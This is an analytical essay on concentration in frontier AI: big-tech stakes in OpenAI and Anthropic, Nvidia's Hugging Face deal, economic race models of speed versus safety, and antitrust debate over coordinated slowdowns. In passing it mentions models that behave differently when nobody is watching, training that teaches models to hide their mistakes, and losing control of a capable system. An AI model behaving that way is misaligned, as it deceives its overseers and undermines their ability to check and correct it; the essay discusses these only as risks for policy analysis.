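In January 2025, the FTC released a staff report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The staff were concerned that the terms could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could give the investors information that their competitors lacked.

All three relationships have since changed a lot. In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would own about 27 percent of it and could use OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which gave OpenAI more freedom to use other suppliers.

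Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by autumn 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), up from $8 billion at the time of the FTC's report. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had committed to invest up to $20 billion more. Google, which had invested $2.55 billion, has pledged up to $40 billion, according to the finance site Parameter.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Amazon was expected to hold 14.7 percent afterwards and Google 13.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026), for a total of 28.4 percent. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, so the cap presumably counts shares differently.

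Neither investor can outvote Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), most of the non-voting shares belong to "strategic business partners". A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally gain votes, but the founders would still have a majority.

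Amazon and Google have other sources of influence:

- **Computing power.** Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 and, according to Parameter, $200 billion on Google's over five years. Spread evenly, that would be about $51 billion a year while both agreements run.
- **Sales.** Cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.
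- **Funding conditions.** Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo.

The funding conditions may matter most for safety, even though the investor has no vote on when to release a model. A developer that delays a model for more testing will probably sell less in the meantime. The delay becomes more expensive if the developer also misses a revenue target and loses part of its funding. The cloud commitments could have a similar effect, because Anthropic has to pay for the computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell.

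A minority stake can also weaken the investor's own incentive to compete. Suppose Google could win a customer from Anthropic who would bring either company $100 in profit. Google would gain $100, but its 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic would lose $13.70 in value, leaving a net gain of $86.30. The net gain would be smaller if Anthropic would have served the customer using Google's cloud, because Google would lose those cloud earnings too. On these numbers, Google still has a strong reason to compete.

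The developers are probably less dependent on any single investor than they were when the FTC collected its documents. Anthropic can play Amazon and Google off against each other, and it can now raise money from the public. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*, reports that the listing raised $81 billion. That is more than Amazon and Google have together pledged, but it would cover only about 19 months of the cloud commitments.

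### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

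Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, describes the deal as a bet that open-source AI will drive Nvidia's growth as its major customers increasingly compete with it. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power of the chips Broadcom supplied to Google doubled in one quarter of 2026. Companies that download open-weight models need hardware to run them and often choose Nvidia, while those that build their products on Google's models may never need an Nvidia chip.

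In October, Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, summarizes the two main questions as whether Nvidia would gain control of a main route by which AI models reach their users, and whether it could use the platform against its rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not these questions. The department has a separate, older investigation into Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips.

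Hugging Face doesn't compete with Nvidia's chips, so the worry is that Nvidia could favour its own products on the platform, rather than that it would be buying up a young rival. Nvidia could do this without closing the platform to anyone. It could make models easier to run on its own chips than on other companies' chips, or show its own Nemotron models first in search results. It might also learn from download figures which models and competing chips were becoming popular before anyone else knew.

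Nvidia has good reasons not to go very far in this direction. It makes money when people use open-weight models, whoever made them, and developers would have less reason to use a platform that treated them badly. They could also move their models elsewhere, since the files are easy to copy. But developers want to publish where the users are, and a whole community is hard to move. Subtle favouritism might therefore be profitable even if openly excluding competitors wouldn't be.

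Nvidia has also said that Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers. This addresses the right concern, but a public promise is weaker than a legal condition. The Department of Justice could seek a binding commitment in a settlement, though someone would then have to check for years that Nvidia wasn't favouring its own products in less obvious ways.

The deal matters for the variety of safety research because researchers outside the large companies can only examine the inner workings of models whose weights they can obtain, and Hugging Face is one of the main places to get them. Evaluators also use the site, and Artificial Analysis publishes sample questions from one of its tests there. There is no sign that Nvidia plans to restrict these uses, but after the deal Nvidia, which sells chips and models, would set the site's rules.

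### The talks with Reflection AI

Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, develops open-weight models. Nvidia already has an $800 million stake in it. On October 10, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more or buy the company outright, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) says the same report also mentioned an acqui-hire, which could give Nvidia the staff and technology without a lengthy review.

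No deal had been announced by the end of November, when *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage. They may come to nothing, or end in a larger minority stake that leaves Reflection independent.

If Nvidia did take over Reflection, it would add another team of open-weight developers to the one it hired from Poolside in August, besides owning the platform where many developers publish their models. None of this would change the top of the rankings. It would mainly affect American open-weight models, which have few strong developers. Customers could still choose Chinese models, but customers who can't use them for security reasons would have fewer alternatives to Nvidia.

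### Acquisitions or the cost of training?

Frontier AI would probably be concentrated even without acquisitions of startups. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To keep the same share of new capacity, a developer has to add 2.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. If it adds the equivalent of 10,000 chips one year, it needs to add 25,000 the next and 62,500 the year after that. Its spending doesn't have to rise quite as fast because chips improve, but few startups can keep this up for long.

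Even Anthropic has had to borrow. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom, at 9 percent interest, that cover part of Anthropic's chip rent. The interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, and would be about $3.8 billion in the first year on the full amount. Investors might accept such terms for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but a startup without a product would struggle to get them.

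China offers a rough comparison, because American companies have not been buying up its leading AI developers, yet those developers are still behind American ones. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Other differences, including American restrictions on chip exports, could also explain the gap, but acquisitions by big tech can't explain much of it.

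Data is harder to assess. Developers need specialized training examples as well as internet text, and companies such as Scale sell those examples. Meta's stake in Scale could have deprived other developers of an important supplier. But Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale after the deal and remained well ahead of Meta, so they must have found what they needed elsewhere or produced it themselves.

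Acquisitions matter more for Google than for any other major developer. Its main models come from the DeepMind team it bought, with later help from people it hired back from Character.AI. Google was already a leader in AI research and might have reached the frontier anyway, but DeepMind might have become a fourth major developer if it had stayed independent. It would have needed a great deal of outside money, and might now resemble Anthropic, which is independent but partly owned by its suppliers.

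Recent deals have not given the other buyers a frontier model, though they may have removed companies that could have built one. Microsoft made a deal with Inflection and Amazon made one with Adept, but neither buyer's own models are among the leaders that Artificial Analysis names. Meta's models also trail the leaders.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much that could matter. Four of the startups in recent licence-and-hire deals trained their own general-purpose or coding models: Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of reaching the frontier on its own, and that their chances were independent. The probability that at least one would have succeeded is

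1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

If each of the four startups had a 5 percent chance of becoming a frontier developer, the chance that at least one would have succeeded is about 19 percent. These chances are guesses, and they probably weren't independent, since a fall in the cost of computing power would have helped all four. But one more developer would matter a lot in such a small group. In a market split equally, going from three companies to four lowers the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 3,333 to 2,500. The recent deals therefore probably didn't cause the present concentration, but there is a reasonable chance that it would be lower without them.

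Minority stakes, by contrast, have probably made frontier capability less concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI needed enormous computing power before they had the revenue to pay for it, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google provided the money and the chips. Other investors might have stepped in, but Poolside's failure to close its funding round in time for its cluster suggests a developer can't count on that. Without these investments, Google might have faced one fewer serious competitor, or its competitors might have arrived later. In exchange, the two leading developers now owe hundreds of billions of dollars to companies that sell their own AI models.

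## Does having fewer competitors make AI developers more careful or less?

If Inflection or Character.AI had become a frontier developer, the existing ones might have rushed to stay ahead of it, or they might have taken more care because customers had another developer to switch to. Economists have modelled both reactions, and research on other industries suggests that which one is more likely depends on who is harmed by an unsafe product and whether buyers can tell that it is unsafe.

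### A race in which skimping on safety helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

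A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams then all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

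- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning gives it *s* on average, and letting a rival win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Three teams choose a safety level of two-thirds, so the risk of disaster is 33 percent, and with four teams it is 50 percent. An extra team raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to pay for its own carelessness, while the advantage from skimping stays the same.

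The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then skimp most on safety, since they can't win otherwise. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, adding a third team to two still raises the risk, from 56 to 63 percent. But if capability matters much more than skimping (*μ* = 4), adding the third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are more teams.

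If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. It gives up when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

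and no more. Extra teams increase the risk here because they tend to make the gap at the top smaller.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help, but the last formula implies that it matters which groups merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and *e* is 0.5. The gap between the top two is 0.3, and the leader's safety level is 0.6. If the leader buys the third team and its capability rises to 1.0, the gap grows to 0.4 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.8. If the second team buys the third instead and its capability rises to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, even though both deals leave two teams. Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Meta's with Scale look more like the second case, since both buyers were trying to catch up.

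The model makes the strong assumptions that the slightest lead decides the race, that the losers can't cause a disaster, and that nobody has customers. It also implies that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that the effect of this information depends on how close the race is. Competitors who learn that they are far apart may stop racing so hard, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. So far, the slightest lead doesn't seem to decide the race in frontier AI, because developers have often lost the top position within weeks or months and kept most of their business.

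### Later models of the AI race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. With more companies in the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them even if they stopped.

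The number of developers also determines whether it helps to give companies more resources. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that extra resources may go partly into safety and improve the outcome when a market has few developers, but make the outcome more dangerous when it has many. A rich parent company or investor might therefore make a startup safer or more dangerous, depending on how many competitors there are. Nobody has measured whether frontier AI has few enough developers for extra resources to make it safer.

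Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the effect of adding laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Moving more slowly gives safety research time to catch up. A lab will accept another month of delay only if that reduces the total risk by at least

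*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own part of the shared risk. The second is the fear of losing the prize to someone else. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 7.5 percent and *π* = 0.5, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule bound all the labs, nobody could get ahead and they would together count the whole risk, so the hurdle would be just *r*.

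| | Risk reduction needed for a month's delay | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario, so these figures aren't forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Comparing the rows is more useful. Removing one of three labs reduces the risk somewhat, but a common rule reduces it far more and leaves all three in business. The risk with three separate labs would also be much lower, at 12 percent, if arriving early gave them no advantage in the market.

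The table is based on the assumption that three labs moving at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. Gan also considers a version in which each lab has a fixed risk of its own. Labs may then race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

In another recent model, competition can also make companies too hesitant. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two developers that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but it reveals to both companies whether the technology is safe. Compared with what would maximize their joint profits, they release too early in a rush to be first when the risk is moderate, and they wait too much when it is somewhat higher, each hoping the other will take the risk. If the risk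 is high enough, neither releases early, with or without competition.

Two developers are more likely to rush when their technologies have similar flaws. Being first is most valuable if both products turn out to be safe, which happens more often when the products are alike. Acquisitions that leave the remaining developers with similar technology could therefore make them rush more, even though there are fewer of them.

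All of these models except the last leave out customers who might reward a safer product. Gan holds each lab's safety spending fixed and leaves sales to customers out of the lab's payoff. The models support the claim that a race for a large prize gets more dangerous with more racers, but they can't show whether this effect outweighs customer pressure for safer products.

### When customers reward safety

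Suppose a safety improvement would cost a developer $5 million a year. Without it, some customers would switch to a safer rival and the developer would lose $10 million in profit, so it pays for the improvement. Then suppose a merger removes the rival. Unhappy customers' only alternative would be to stop using AI, and few of them would. The developer would then lose just $2 million by skipping the improvement, which is less than the improvement costs, so it would leave the product as it is.

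This works for some AI failures. Anthropic has promoted the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and rivals have to match it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* is sceptical of that strategy but accepts that upset customers put pressure on developers to fix unreliable or untrustworthy models. Once one company has a fix, the others have more reason to find their own. Tsoy's travel agencies, which pay when their chatbots misbehave, would behave similarly.

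But customers have to be able to see the difference. If only 40 percent of the customers in the example can tell which product is safer, the developer loses $4 million by skipping the improvement, less than the $5 million the improvement would cost. A business customer can count how often a chatbot gives wrong answers but can't easily find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon or behave differently when nobody is watching. Buyers of medicines have a similar problem, and regulators deal with it by requiring trials before a drug goes on sale.

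When the harm falls on other people, customers may even prefer the less careful product, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests or slow the model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace. Tsoy's measure of welfare excludes harm to consumers from accidents, so even that fairly favourable model doesn't show that competition produces enough safety for the public.

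A monopolist can be careless about other people too. Suppose an AI product would bring its developer $10 million in profit if it is safe. If it isn't, it would cause $100 million of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $20 million. The developer gains from releasing it as long as the probability *p* that it is unsafe satisfies

(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × 20

or whenever *p* is below 33 percent. If customers would gain another $20 million beyond what they pay, society as a whole gains only when

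(1 − *p*) × 30 > *p* × 100

which means a *p* below 23 percent. So a monopolist would release a product with a 30 percent risk, although society would be better off without it. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's interests match society's only if the harm to others, divided by the developer's own liability, equals the customers' benefit divided by the developer's profit. Here the ratios are 4 and 2. Removing competitors wouldn't bring them closer together, but making the developer pay for more of the damage would.

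### Hospitals, vehicle inspections and nuclear plants

English hospitals provide some of the best evidence that competition can save lives. Until 2006, family doctors generally sent patients to a local hospital. The National Health Service then told doctors to offer a choice of at least five hospitals, and set up a website where patients could compare distances and waiting times. It paid hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis and let them keep any surplus.

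Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals that had many competitors nearby with more isolated ones, before and after the change. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that heart attack patients' 30-day survival rate was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. There was a similar gap in deaths from all causes. The hospitals did this without detectably spending more, and the researchers valued the lives saved in 2007 at about $479 million.

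Fixed prices probably helped, because a hospital couldn't attract patients by offering cheaper and worse care. Research on the 1990s, when English hospitals negotiated their prices, found that more competition was associated with more heart attack deaths. Patients also had a direct interest in good care and some information about where to get it. By 2007 they were moving towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart attack survival.

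Vehicle emissions tests show that competition can encourage inspectors to break the rules when customers don't want the safer service. Car owners want to pass, but the pollution from their cars harms other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors passed considerably more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

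The nuclear industry is a third case. Around the turn of the century, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the US commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some people feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the unsold ones before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. One plausible reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner gains by preventing faults that would shut it down. Federal inspectors also monitored the reactors. The study is less relevant to mergers than the other two because it examined a change in owners' incentives, not in the number of competitors.

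AI resembles hospitals when a failure hurts the customer, who can measure it, as with wrong answers or software that breaks. Emissions tests are the closer comparison for misuse and loss of control, which worry safety researchers most, because the victims are mostly other people and customers may like a permissive model. Nuclear power is closer in one way, since a serious accident could ruin an AI developer too. But AI has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors who can shut down a plant, and making a model safer doesn't necessarily make it earn more.

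The problem in the inspection study could also affect outside audits of AI companies. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks each to appoint an independent external auditor, as Gan describes. If many auditors compete for a few rich clients, a strict one might lose business to a lenient one. Changing the amount of competition among AI developers wouldn't solve this.

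### How AI developers respond to their rivals

There is little direct evidence on AI developers, but some of their policies mention rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check that any such change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm before making it, and to announce the change.

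Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals for a decision that also suits them commercially, but both changes are what the race models predict.

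The heads of two leading laboratories said in January 2026 that they would rather slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Rivals may also copy each other's good practices. But it is hard to tell how much of the overlap between leading developers' voluntary safety measures came from competition, because governments, researchers and employees were also asking for them.

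Experiments can isolate the effect of competition better, though they are further from real decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with three levels of maximum risk. Participants took more chances when they were behind. If companies behave in the same way, an acquisition that puts one developer far ahead might lead it to take fewer risks and its rivals to take more. In the Armstrong model with public information, by contrast, a team that is far behind gives up.

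None of this shows what happens when the number of developers changes. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see each other, Google and perhaps the Chinese laboratories as rivals, and Adept's disappearance didn't change that. Most deals with startups probably have little immediate effect on the race at the frontier, because the startups were too far behind the leaders to put pressure on them. A deal would matter more if the startup was about to catch up, or if the deal gave a large company the people it needed to catch up.

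### Could rivals slow down without merging?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, and the promise was one way to reduce the number of competitors at that stage.

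In the Armstrong model, such a promise works by lowering enmity. A team that is content to see a careful rival win gains little from skimping on safety, and when enmity is zero (*e* = 0), it takes full precautions. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would itself decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to winning. A company that expects to win, or that distrusts its competitors, can easily conclude that the conditions haven't been met. Its investors would also have to accept its helping a rival.

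One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule for everyone. In Gan's three-lab calculation, if one lab cuts research to the level that a common rule would set, the other two reduce the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas the common rule would have lowered it to 6 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a single company's commitment, provided that competitors believe it.

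Fudenberg and Koh explain why companies may keep developing AI even when they would all like to stop. In their model, a company continues while the percentage gain in its profits from going further exceeds the risk of a disaster that ends the industry. Suppose another month of development would raise its profits by 3 percent. If that month carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4 percent, it would rather stop, but only if the rival stops too. Two competing companies always go at least as far as a monopolist would, because a strong rival makes further progress more valuable.

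If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk gets much higher. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each company doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also lead each company to wait for the other to stop first.

Even good monitoring isn't enough if the companies think the danger is small. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of two developers, finds that when the risk is low enough, two companies that start at the same level can't sustain a permanent slowdown. The companies might consider the risk that low while the public, which would suffer most of the harm, still wanted them to slow down.

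### The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, is another obstacle to an agreement, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce or develop risk breaking it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may discourage even useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing and sharing information about risks.

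In September 2026, Amodei called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate on slowing development. FTC chairman Ferguson responded on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was speaking personally and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The administration's phrase suggests that the companies wanted protection from challengers.

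Senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to defence legislation, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). A lawsuit, apparently brought by customers, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

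The White House accord that followed on September 29 covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. Lawyers and economists still disagree about whether a slowdown would need new legislation. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or if such cooperation needed special protection.

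Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis. Gan defines the common rule as the research level that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, much as a cartel maximizes its members' joint profits. The labs would gain from this rule even if they cared nothing about the public, so leading companies' desire to slow down together doesn't prove that the slowdown would be good for anyone else. The companies could save billions of dollars on research, keep selling their existing models and use the rules to hold back newcomers.

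But the same argument doesn't show that a slowdown would be bad. If the risk is anywhere near the levels in these models, the public would gain far more from avoiding a catastrophe than it would lose by waiting for better AI. An exemption could be much narrower than the one the companies reportedly sought. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on the pace of research and safety standards from agreements on prices or output. Congress could also require a public agency to approve each agreement, monitor compliance and set an end date.

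A merger between two leading developers would let them slow down without needing an agreement with each other, but customers would have one less choice and the other developers would still be racing. A supervised limit on how fast developers advance could cover all of them while leaving them to compete on price, reliability and [safety methods](#).

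## What happens to a safety programme when its company is absorbed?

When a larger company absorbs a developer, there may be one fewer group to catch other developers' mistakes, even if the buyer is as careful as the startup. But every extra developer is also another company that could cause an accident.

### Three checks or three risks

Suppose three groups look for a dangerous flaw in a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their methods are unrelated, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.008. If they all use the same method, and therefore miss the same flaws, the probability is 0.2, the same as with one group.

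Real groups are probably somewhere in between, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. Imagine that 10 percent of flaws are of a kind that no existing method can detect, and that each group independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each group still misses 20 percent overall, but the probability that all three miss a flaw is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

If a buyer shuts down one of the groups, this figure rises only to 0.111. If the groups' methods were unrelated, it would rise from 0.008 to 0.04, a fivefold increase. Losing a group therefore matters most when its methods differ from the other groups'.

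Fewer developers are better if one careless developer is enough for a disaster. If three developers each have a 20 percent chance of causing one, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488

With two developers it is 0.36, so an acquisition makes everyone safer, as long as it doesn't make the buyer more dangerous.

The first calculation applies to flaws that many developers share, such as a training method that teaches models to hide their mistakes. One group can find and publish the problem, and then everyone can fix it. The second applies to harm that a single release could cause. If one company publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, the caution of the others doesn't help much. The same is true if one company loses control of a very capable system.

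Some risks have both features, because developers can test each other's models. Suppose each of three developers has a 20 percent chance of building a dangerous model, but the other two test it before release and each has a 50 percent chance of catching the problem. The chance that a given developer releases a dangerous model falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance that at least one of the three does is about 14 percent. It would be 19 percent with two developers and 20 percent with one, so having more developers is safer. But if each tester misses the problem 80 percent of the time, having more developers raises the risk, from 20 percent with one to 29 percent with two and 34 percent with three.

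The argument for variety depends on whether developers are good at finding each other's problems and act on what they learn. They have rarely tried, though in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Those models were already on sale, so the tests came too late to stop their release.

### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as part of the sale to Google in January 2014. They got one, but its members' names have largely stayed secret. Analytics India Magazine cites a report in the Economist that the agreement gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. That would be an unusually strong safeguard, but there is no public record of any decision by the board.

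DeepMind's managers later tried to gain more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to The Verge, oversight of DeepMind's future work went to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. DeepMind replied that it still had "operational autonomy".

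DeepMind's health work also lost its outside reviewers, a panel that had examined the company's projects with Britain's National Health Service since 2016. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that the panel ended in April 2019, the same month Google cancelled a new external council on AI ethics.

DeepMind's safety research continued after the acquisition. In 2017, DeepMind and OpenAI researchers developed a way to train AI from human preferences, which later became a standard method for making chatbots helpful and less harmful. In 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for studying what happens inside a language model. DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it would respond to them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard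 from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits the latest version of the framework with covering manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using models inside the company.

DeepMind's safety programme continued under Google's ownership and probably benefited from Google's money and computing power. But DeepMind never obtained the formal power to refuse its owner. More than twelve years after the sale, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

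Ownership may also affect what researchers can publish about rivals. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research on generative AI. One source said DeepMind had held back a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. Another person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws. If the first account is right, commercial rivalry interfered with labs checking each other's models, which is what makes a variety of labs useful. But an independent DeepMind with its own chatbot might have done the same.

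Google may not be responsible for every change at DeepMind since 2014. Google DeepMind has dropped its earlier opposition to military uses of its AI, for example, but according to the index, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no parent company, also moved towards military work.

### OpenAI's board and Microsoft's job offers

In November 2023, the threat that Microsoft might hire OpenAI's staff was enough to overturn a decision by OpenAI's board, even though no acquisition took place. OpenAI's parent was then a non-profit whose directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On November 17, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

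Three days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

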